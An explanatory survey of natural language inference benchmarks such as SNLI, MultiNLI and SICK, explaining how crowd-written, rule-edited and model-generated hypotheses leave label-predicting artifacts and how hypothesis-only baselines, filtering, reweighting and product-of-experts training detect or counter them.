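# How hypothesis-writing rules create artifacts and expose model weaknesses in natural language inference benchmarks

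## What is natural language inference, and who writes the hypotheses?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from another, called the premise, conflicts with it, or does neither. Researchers use large collections of such pairs, each labeled with the correct answer, to test how well computer models understand language. The task suits this purpose because judging what follows from a sentence requires knowing what it means, and the simple answer format should add little other difficulty. Most premises come from existing text, while most hypotheses are produced for the benchmark by paid workers, editing rules, sentence frames with slots, or language models. The meaning of a benchmark score depends a good deal on which of these methods was used.

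The answer attached to a pair is its label, and there are usually three. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated them with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and these hypotheses:

| Label | Relation to the premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | the hypothesis follows from it | There are animals outdoors. |
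| Neutral | the premise leaves the hypothesis open | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | the premise rules the hypothesis out | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The entailment holds because dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. The premise does not establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether anyone threw a stick, so that hypothesis is neutral. The contradiction holds if "the pets" are the same dogs, because running dogs cannot also be sitting on a couch. That assumption seems safe here, but it causes problems in other pairs.

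The task began with two labels, True and False. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran it in 2005 as a shared test called Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE), and described it in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from the research network PASCAL. The organisers had applications in mind, such as a program that looks for an answer to "What does Peugeot manufacture?" and should recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's car factory supports the answer "cars". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) traces the use of three labels to the fourth RTE challenge in 2008.

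### Textual entailment is not logical entailment

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis when there is no possible situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis is false. NLI researchers use the word more loosely. Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish three grades of inference that NLI groups under this label. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" does not guarantee, by its form or by the meanings of its words, that some students failed, but most people take it to imply that, and it may well count as entailment in an NLI dataset.

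Dagan and his co-organisers included this looseness in their definition. A text entails a hypothesis if people reading the text would typically infer it, even if the inference is only very probable. One of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have died of his wounds the following year, but the organisers marked the pair True. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats the standard wording, that a human reader would infer the hypothesis is "most likely true".

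Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, use many counterexamples to show that neither textual nor logical entailment guarantees the other. "There are Algerians in Paris" textually entails "There are Algerians in France", but does not logically entail it, since Paris could come to belong to another country. The axioms of arithmetic may logically entail a very difficult theorem, but they do not textually entail it, because no ordinary reader would arrive at it from the axioms. Korman, Mack and colleagues propose that a text entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring it. They also drop the appeal to probability, because a hypothesis can be almost certain without being entailed. If John bought one of a million raffle tickets, he almost certainly lost, but "John lost the raffle" does not follow from "John entered the raffle".

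The benchmarks never quite settled whether a label requires certainty or only high probability. The instructions for the two largest datasets say "definitely", whereas *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) describes the labels as normally meaning "most likely" true or false. The difference probably matters less often than it might seem, since *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) finds that most NLI benchmarks lean heavily towards explicit entailments, which follow from the wording and grammar without further reasoning or world knowledge.

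Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the usual practice "entailment by democracy", meaning that a pair has whatever label typical annotators think it has. Some researchers wanted this. Christopher Manning, who later helped create the 2015 dataset, argued in 2006 that the judges should be careful, moderately informed people, not specialists in meaning. This is a reasonable way to study how people read, but people make systematic errors of reasoning. Where annotators share an error, a model can score well by reproducing it and can lose marks for an answer that a logician would defend.

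### SNLI and MultiNLI

Two datasets dominate the research on this subject. One is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues built in 2015. It has about 570,000 sentence pairs, while earlier hand-labelled RTE sets held fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few to train a neural network. Its premises are photo captions from an existing collection, Flickr30k. About 2,500 people wrote the hypotheses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

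Each worker saw a caption, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions for it: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. The procedure kept the three labels balanced and let workers write whatever they liked within the task. Their hypotheses were short, averaging about eight words, compared with fourteen for the premises. The workers' guidance page included a warning against reusing the same sentence for many different captions.

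The worker started with a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, quickly and for money, rather than judging two existing sentences. This process introduces annotation artifacts, which are surface patterns that predict the label because of how people made the data.

For about a tenth of the pairs, including all those reserved for testing, Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to choose a label. The label chosen by a majority of the five, counting the original author, became the "gold" label. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, the majority overruled the author on 7%, and 2% had no majority. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* reviews research indicating that people's judgments on SNLI and its successor differ by more than noise and worker error can explain.

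That successor is the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* because photo captions are a narrow kind of English. Captions describe concrete, visible scenes, so SNLI contains very little about time, belief, or what should or might happen. MultiNLI draws its premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, telephone conversations and travel guides. The writing procedure stayed almost the same. For each line of text, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The corpus contains 433,000 pairs, and its premises average 22 words, longer than SNLI's.

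Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The test data have a "matched" part from those five genres and a "mismatched" part from the other five, so researchers can see whether a model handles genres it was not trained on. But the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for both parts, following much the same instructions, so a new genre changes the premises far more than it changes the workers' writing habits.

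Williams and colleagues found that workers who could write hypotheses freely rarely just added, replaced or moved a single word of the premise. Such hypotheses make up 1.6% of the examples in SNLI and 1.2% in MultiNLI. A test made of one-word edits is easy to interpret, but it is unlike most of a model's training data.

### The same-event convention

Bowman and colleagues give the example of the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. Both readings are valid, but a dataset needs one policy for every pair. If the policy doesn't assume a shared event, almost no sentences contradict each other except sweeping general statements. If it does, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme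 Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because the same event cannot be both an appointment and a lunch.

SNLI follows the same-event policy, which is workable because both sentences describe one photograph. Nobody has to decide whether a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about a sandwich. A worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can assume the dog is the photo's main subject and write a false caption about the same dog.

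The convention produces labels that surprise people who don't know it. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) lists "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar" as a contradiction. A man can hold both, but the label rests on the further assumption that a caption mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene, so a caption for a man with two instruments would have mentioned both. Similarly, "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi" under SNLI's rules, whereas the older RTE datasets would have labeled the pair neutral. Some SNLI labels therefore depend partly on what the sentences mean in English and partly on the dataset's own rules, which a model can apply only if it has been trained on the data or given the rules.

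### Four sources of hypotheses

A hypothesis-generation rule, as broadly defined here, is any instruction, edit or template that turns a premise into a hypothesis with an intended label. The SNLI and MultiNLI instructions are very permissive rules that crowd workers carried out. The dataset ANLI used a stricter rule. Its annotators wrote hypotheses specifically to defeat a strong model, so the hypotheses depend on details such as a date, a number or a comparison, as *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) notes, which uses SNLI and ANLI as its two test datasets.

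Creating hypotheses by editing premises according to a rule removes most of the writer's freedom. Glockner and colleagues took premises from SNLI and replaced one word in each. The relation between the old word and the new one determined the intended label. A synonym or a hypernym (a more general term, as "animal" is for "dog") should give entailment, while an antonym or a mutually exclusive co-hyponym (a sibling under the same general term, as "cat" is for "dog") should give contradiction. Such rules can produce errors that no person would make, such as replacing Jordan with Syria in a sentence about Michael Jordan, so the researchers filtered out improbable word sequences and had three workers check every remaining pair.

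With a template, a program generates the premise as well as the hypothesis by filling slots in a sentence frame from word lists. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used frames such as "The [noun] by the [noun] [verb]", which yields "The lawyer by the actor ran" as a premise and "The actor ran" as a hypothesis that does not follow. They generated a thousand pairs from each frame. The grammar of the frame determines the label, so no one has to annotate the pairs, and the experimenters control exactly which words the two sentences share. However, the pairs from one frame lack variety because they differ mainly in vocabulary.

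Language models are the newest source of hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), several models did the SNLI workers' job, writing a hypothesis for each label. The researchers then checked 300 pairs per model by hand and excluded PaLM 2's output because they agreed with fewer than 80% of its labels. In *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024), a very large model tuned on MultiNLI receives only a premise and writes both the hypothesis and the label.

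Three edits recur in research on model weaknesses, and one invented premise can illustrate them all: "A man is playing a guitar in the kitchen."

- Word substitution: "A man is playing a guitar in the *bathroom*" (contradiction, by the same-event convention).
- Negation: "A man is *not* playing a guitar in the kitchen" (contradiction).
- Replacement by a more general term: "A man is playing an *instrument* in the kitchen" (entailment).

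The type of edit alone does not determine the label. Replacing a word with a synonym gives entailment, but reversing the third edit, by changing "instrument" to "guitar", gives neutral because the instrument might be a flute.

### The models

Researchers have run three generations of models on these tests. The early neural models, from roughly 2015 to 2018, represent each word as a list of numbers called a word embedding, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings. Some of these models compress each sentence separately and then compare the results. Others match words in the premise with similar words in the hypothesis; one of these, Decomposable Attention, ignores word order, while another, ESIM, reads each sentence in sequence. All of them learn the task from SNLI or MultiNLI. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its relatives first learn to predict missing words in a large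 amount of ordinary text, and researchers then train them further, or fine-tune them, on NLI pairs. Large language models, such as those behind today's chatbots, can do the task without fine-tuning when an experimenter describes it in a prompt. *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses SNLI and MultiNLI to evaluate these large language models.

A prompted model therefore gets its information about the labels only from the prompt and its training data, which may include copies of the public datasets. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses a typical prompt. The prompt defines entailment as "most likely true given the premise" and contradiction as "most likely false", leaves neutral for the rest, and specifies a one-word answer. It does not mention that both sentences describe the same event. If a model interprets the two boat sentences as reports of separate sinkings,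 "neutral" is a reasonable answer under those instructions but an error under SNLI's convention.

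## How do crowd workers' hypotheses give away the label?

The simplest way to look for artifacts in an NLI dataset is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone, which researchers call a hypothesis-only baseline. If it predicts the labels better than chance, the hypotheses must contain clues to the labels.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and two-word sequences. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test items. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35% on each test set. The MultiNLI scores are close, as expected if the clues come from the workers and not from the genre of the premise.

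A classifier with no clues would be right a third of the time, so these figures don't mean that two thirds of SNLI hypotheses contain a usable clue. If fastText classified some items correctly from clues and assigned labels at random to the rest, it would need clues that settle the label in about half of SNLI and 30% of MultiNLI to reach its scores. This estimate is rough because real clues only make a label more likely, but it still amounts to many items solved without reading the premise.

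### What workers wrote for each label

One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." In the neutral one, she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and in the contradiction, she is *not* taking money for any of them. All three show patterns that Gururangan and colleagues found across the dataset.

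A worker who needs a sentence that is definitely true can write one that is less specific than the premise. Entailed hypotheses therefore contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" where the premise mentioned a dog, a guitar or a beach. Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and words for men and women with "person" or "human".

Workers writing a neutral hypothesis had to add something plausible that the premise doesn't establish. They often added a purpose or cause, or a modifier such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", so these modifiers and the word "because" are clues to the neutral label. For contradictions they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or a stock sentence that conflicts with almost any caption. For example, they wrote that a person was sleeping, and so not doing what the premise describes, or naked, and so not wearing the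 clothes it mentions. "Cat" is also a clue to contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

Phrases can be stronger clues than single words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the training data for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed. In SNLI, 96.4% of the hypotheses containing "in this picture" are entailments, and 85.2% of those containing "video games" are contradictions. A classifier that used only these patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one limited to single words.

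The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Adding a purpose makes a neutral hypothesis longer, and some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailment pairs, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

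The workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions. The earlier example about two dogs running through a field comes from SNLI's guidelines. Its entailed hypothesis uses "animals" and "outdoors" and omits the number of dogs, and its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by collecting a second batch of hypotheses with a different example.

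### Measuring how strongly a word predicts a label

To find the give-away words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label. PMI compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label equals the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label), where p(label | word) is the share of hypotheses containing the word that have the label. PMI is zero if the word makes no difference to how likely the label is, positive if it makes the label more likely, and negative if it makes it less likely.

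As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 hypotheses contain the word "no", that 800 of them are contradictions, and that each label makes up a third of the dataset. The PMI of "no" and contradiction is then log(0.8/0.333), or about 0.88 with natural logarithms. A word that occurs only in contradictions would have the highest possible value, log 3, or about 1.10.

Rare words can reach that maximum by chance. A word that occurs in ten hypotheses, all contradictions, has a PMI of 1.10, although ten cases are of little use to a classifier. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each raw count before calculating PMI. If the other 200 hypotheses with "no" are split evenly between the other two labels, the counts for "no" become 900, 200 and 200, and its PMI falls only to 0.73. The rare word's counts become 110, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to 0.06.

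Even the highest-ranked words are uncommon. The top five for contradiction in SNLI each occur in only 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions, so a handful of words cannot explain a score of 67%. The classifier must be combining many small patterns in how workers write, and removing a few words from the dataset would not eliminate them.

### Easy and Hard test items

A model that reads both sentences can use these clues as well. To see how much its score might owe to them, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. Items that fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone were Easy, and the rest were Hard. They then tested three strong models of the time, all trained on the full training data. The best was the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN):

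| Test set | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The other two models, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, showed similar gaps. DIIN was still right on most Hard items, so it was not relying on the hypothesis alone. However, its overall score did not show the large difference in its accuracy between the two kinds of item.

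The Hard set is a skewed sample of inference problems. It includes items whose clues point to the wrong label, such as an entailed hypothesis containing "no", and a model that gives clues any weight will tend to get these items wrong. Hard items may also be difficult for unrelated reasons, so the gap alone does not prove that full models use the clues.

Later models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy at 80.3% on the same SNLI Hard set and 90.5% overall. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained version of BERT, scored 82.7% on the Hard set and 91.7% overall.

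### Hypotheses written to order and pairs that people only judged

If the clues come from asking people to write a sentence for a given label, the clues should be weaker in datasets where people only chose labels for existing pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) compared a neural hypothesis-only model, trained separately on each of ten datasets, with always choosing the most common label. In five of the datasets, people judged pairs that someone else or a program had assembled. In three more, programs converted data from other language tasks into NLI pairs.

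| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Hypothesis-only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written to order | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | written to order | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
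| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | converted | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | converted | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model beat the commonest label on six of the ten datasets. In proportion to that baseline, its biggest gains were on the two that workers wrote to order, although in percentage points it gained slightly more on SPR than on MultiNLI. On three of the five judged datasets it gained nothing. (The MultiNLI figures are for development data, because the test labels were not public.)

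Individual words show the same contrast. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" in their SNLI sample were contradictions, as were all 52 containing "Nobody". In MPE, where the hypotheses are simplified photo captions written without a label in mind, even the most skewed words were much closer to an even split across labels.

This fits the idea that writing hypotheses to fit a requested label creates the clues, but the four datasets on which the model gained nothing are also the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer. A small dataset may contain clues that a neural model has too few examples to learn. That seems to be true of SICK. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and tested it on SICK. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks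 a random item with a given label above a random item without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The SNLI-trained model scored 0.63 on SICK, and a model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.61. A dataset can therefore contain clues even if a hypothesis-only model trained on it does no better than always choosing the most common label. On JOCI, the SNLI-trained model scored 0.51 and the MultiNLI-trained model scored 0.46, so MultiNLI's clues were slightly misleading there.

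A high hypothesis-only score sometimes reflects knowledge about the world rather than an artifact of how the hypotheses were written. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient, and a model can guess correctly that this is true of "experts" and false of "the campaign". Such knowledge still lets the model skip the inference from the premise.

Poliak and colleagues asked that new datasets report a hypothesis-only baseline, and some still do. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, gives only the hypotheses to two versions of the language model Gemma. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are 21% to 29%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. *SEA-NLI* concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. However, these are general-purpose instruction-following models. Unless they were also trained on labeled hypotheses from this dataset,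 they had little opportunity to learn its particular clues, so their low scores are weak evidence that it has none.

### Why deleting the easy items does not solve the problem

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the Easy items and training on the rest can create new artifacts. In the invented counts used earlier, "no" appears in 800 contradictions and in 100 hypotheses under each other label. Deleting the contradictions leaves 200 hypotheses with "no", none of them contradictions. A model trained on them could learn that "no" rules contradiction out, which is a worse rule than treating "no" as a sign of contradiction.

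Deleting items that contain clues also removes good examples. The word "animal" is a clue to entailment, but a model should still learn that a dog is an animal. The problem is that some clues appear more often with one label than with others, so Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing them across labels instead.

Liu and colleagues replied that deletion can be more selective, targeting phrases such as "There are no" instead of the word "no". They removed every SNLI training item that contained a pattern at least 80% predictive of one label and then balanced the labels, which left about two thirds of the data. ESIM's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9% on their own set of hard items, whose patterns all point to wrong labels, but its overall accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. Lowering the threshold to 50% left only 4% of the training data, and ESIM's accuracy on the hard items dropped to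 53.8%.

Both approaches target clues that researchers have already identified. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied AFLite, an algorithm that doesn't need a list of known clues. It uses RoBERTa's internal representation of each pair to train many simple classifiers on random parts of the dataset, then counts how often they label each held-out pair correctly. It deletes the most predictable pairs and repeats the process.

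AFLite reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data, while a random cut to the same size lowered it only to 88.3%. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite removed plain, correct items along with the clues. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa still scored 48.5%, down from 72.0% but well above the third expected from guessing among balanced labels. However, filtering can leave the labels unbalanced, which would raise the score even without clues.

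Filtering may never be finished. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show why with four tiny reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four word pairs without learning what "not" does, and it will then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this memorization, but it would also leave nothing to learn from, since the meaning of "not good" is itself a regular link between a word pair and a label.

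Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that filtering only hides the subtler clues. They propose instead training models on the items with clues and testing them on the items that go against those clues. When they used a hypothesis-only model (or its equivalent for a task with paired questions) to divide four datasets this way, removing the counterexamples from training lowered accuracy on the test items by an average of 15.8 points. This method exposes reliance on clues but does not by itself produce a better model.

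### Training a model to discount the clues

Training items can be reweighted instead of deleted. Zhang and colleagues gave each item a weight of 1/p(label | hypothesis), using a hypothesis-only model to estimate the probability. In the invented example, each of the 800 contradictions with "no" gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of the other 200 items gets 1/0.1, or 10. The weighted total is then 1,000 for every label, so "no" stops being a clue to the label.

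The weights become extremely large when the estimated probability is close to zero, so Zhang and colleagues had to smooth them. With moderate smoothing, DIIN's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.4% on the Hard SNLI items but fell from 93.5% to 80.7% on the Easy ones.

Product-of-experts training uses a hypothesis-only model differently. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a limited model that can use only a known shortcut. They then train the main model in combination with it. For every label, they multiply the two models' probabilities and rescale the results to add up to one:

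combined(label) ∝ main(label) × limited(label)

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) counters the clues in crowd workers' hypotheses by combining the main model's predictions with those of a limited model that is given only the hypothesis. Training penalizes errors in the combined prediction but adjusts only the main model, which the researchers then use alone.

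Suppose that the main model is undecided and gives each label a third. The combined prediction then equals that of the hypothesis-only model, and the penalty, the negative logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label, depends on the clue:

| Clue in the hypothesis | Hypothesis-only probability of the correct label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| points to the correct label | 0.90 | 0.11 |
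| none | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| points to a wrong label | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The main model gains almost nothing from learning that "nobody" signals contradiction, because the combined model already labels those items correctly. It gains most from items where the clue points to the wrong label, and there it has to learn something else, ideally how the hypothesis relates to the premise. He, Zha and Wang (2019) developed a closely related method at about the same time in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes product-of-experts training as widely used.

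The gains are modest. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on Hard SNLI items from 80.5% to 82.2%, but its overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. InferSent, an older model that encodes each sentence separately, gained 4.8 points on the Hard items and lost 3.9 overall.

The method assumes that, given the label, the clue is independent of everything else in the item. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Clark and colleagues added an artificial clue to MultiNLI hypotheses, along with a second mark that showed whether the clue was reliable. Where the clue carried no information about the label, the main model learned to cancel out the limited model's contribution. It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the clue pointed to, compared with the one third expected if it had ignored the clue. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the limited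 model's predictions largely fixed this.

The method also discounts only the shortcut the limited model captures. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with a hypothesis-only model, its score on HANS, the template-based test by McCoy and colleagues, fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. The shortcuts in HANS depend on words the two sentences share, which a hypothesis-only model cannot detect.

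In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI. Product-of-experts training reduced its agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, which suggests it relied less on artifacts, while accuracy fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%.

Mathew gives each item less weight the more confident the hypothesis-only model is, *whether or not that model is right*. Items with a misleading clue therefore lose weight too. Despite the paper's title, this is not true product-of-experts training, which multiplies the two models' predictions and gives those items the most weight. The graph comparing different strengths of this weighting shows a simulation, not trained models.

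The study also gives two accuracies for its hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.80%, and only the second is compatible with the reported agreement of 45.00%. If one model is right on 57.7% of items and another on 89.1%, both must be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8%. If the hypothesis-only model's accuracy is 45.80%, a perfect model would agree with it on 45.8% of items, so the reweighted model's agreement is close to what correct answers alone would produce.

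## Do hypotheses written by rules or by language models avoid these clues?

Replacing crowd workers with editing rules or a language model removes the workers' writing habits from a dataset, but not the cause of the clues. Any method of writing hypotheses creates an artifact if it leaves a visible trace and most hypotheses with that trace have the same label.

### How an editing rule becomes a clue

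Suppose that a program produces 300 hypotheses by editing premises such as "A child is closing the door". It applies each of three rules 100 times:

| Rule | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | A child is not closing the door. | Contradiction |
| Substitute a synonym | A child is shutting the door. | Entailment |
| Add a modifier | A tired child is closing the door. | Neutral |

A classifier that is given only the hypotheses, and predicts contradiction whenever one contains "not", will label those 100 correctly. If it guesses between entailment and neutral for the other 200, it will get about half of them right, for a total of about 200 out of 300. That is 66.7%, close to the 67.0% that fastText scored on SNLI.

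Using each rule for several labels removes the clue. The same premise can also be paired with "A child is not opening the door", which is an entailment if both sentences describe the same event, and "The child is not tired", which is neutral. The next table assumes that each label still has 100 hypotheses in total and gives the best expected score for a classifier that uses only how often "not" occurs with each label.

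| Labels of the 100 hypotheses with "not" | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100 contradictions | 200 of 300 (67%) |
| 60 contradictions, 20 entailments, 20 neutral | 140 of 300 (47%) |
| an equal share of each label | 100 of 300 (33%) |

With the original three rules, a classifier that sees both sentences can get a perfect score without knowing what any word means. It answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis has an extra "not", "neutral" if it has some other extra word, and "entailment" if one word differs. A hypothesis-only baseline would miss part of this problem, because nothing in "A child is shutting the door" shows that a program substituted a synonym.

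### Negation in SICK

Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, introduced a dataset of about 10,000 pairs called SICK, short for Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge. Its purpose was to test whether systems can combine the meanings of words into the meaning of a sentence. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, describe how they made it for a competition. They simplified captions of photographs and videos, applied up to three kinds of edit to each one, and then paired the results:

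| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Simplified caption | The turtle is following the fish |
| Similar meaning | The turtle is following the red fish |
| Contradictory or contrasting meaning | The turtle isn't following the fish |
| Mostly the same words, different meaning | The fish is following the turtle |

No edit had a fixed label. Ten people judged each pair, and a majority vote set its label. But the edits that produced contrasting sentences often inserted a negative word, and people usually judged those pairs to be contradictions, so the rules were still linked to the labels.

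Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), in *Illinois-LH*, measured how strong it was. One feature of their competition system recorded only whether either sentence contained "not", "no" or "nobody". They trained classifiers on this feature and on others, and reported the accuracy for each label:

| What the classifier uses | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | 85.4% | 0.0% | 86.4% | 61.0% |
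| Word overlap | 82.9% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| Word overlap and antonyms | 83.6% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| All features | 86.5% | 83.3% | 77.0% | 84.2% |

The negation classifier evidently answered "contradiction" when it found a negative word and "neutral" otherwise. This crude rule recognized more contradictions than the full system did. Its overall accuracy barely reflects this advantage, because always answering "neutral" would score about 57%.

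The reason is that contradictions are scarce. The catalogue record *The SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) dataset for relatedness and entailment* lists 5,595 neutral pairs, 2,821 entailments and 1,424 contradictions. If the rates in the table hold for the whole dataset, about 1,230 contradictions and 820 neutral pairs contain a negative word, so contradictions make up at most 60% of the pairs that contain one. This may help explain why Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model gained nothing on SICK. Even a classifier that checks both sentences for negation gains only about four points.

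The antonym feature is harder to judge. Lai and Hockenmaier built their list from the training data by collecting pairs of phrases that were often aligned in neutral or contradictory sentence pairs but never in entailed ones. Pairs such as "boy" and "girl" or "cat" and "dog" differ in meaning, so the list contains real knowledge about words, but it also partly reflects which substitutions SICK's makers happened to use.

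Marelli and colleagues called the negation shortcut very brittle and noted that it would have failed if they had sometimes combined negation with rearranged words. For example, the premise "The turtle is following the fish" neither entails nor contradicts "The fish isn't following the turtle", despite the negative word. They also found that clues can lie outside the wording, as one team tried a version of its system that exploited the order of the sentences' ID numbers.

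### Bad grammar in FN+

A rule can leave a clue that a list of suspicious words won't reveal. For the dataset FN+, a program replaced words with possible paraphrases, and crowd workers judged how well each new sentence kept the original meaning. In "That is the way the system works", replacing "system" with "framework" is a good replacement, so the new sentence counts as entailed. Bad replacements produce "That is the road the system works" and "That is the way the system creations", which both count as not entailed.

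The second bad replacement is not even grammatical, and a classifier can notice that without the premise. Poliak and colleagues found few frequent give-away words in FN+, yet their hypothesis-only model still beat the most common label. They therefore checked 200 hypotheses for grammar, 50 for each combination of true label and model answer:

| True label | Model's answer | Grammatical hypotheses |
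|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Entailed | 88% |
| Entailed | Not entailed | 68% |
| Not entailed | Entailed | 38% |
| Not entailed | Not entailed | 20% |

Entailed hypotheses were grammatical much more often than non-entailed ones, so grammaticality was a clue to the label. The model seems to have used this clue. Among hypotheses with the same correct label, those it labeled entailed were more often grammatical than those it labeled not entailed. However, the samples are small, and the model may have responded to something that accompanies bad grammar, such as an unusual sequence of words.

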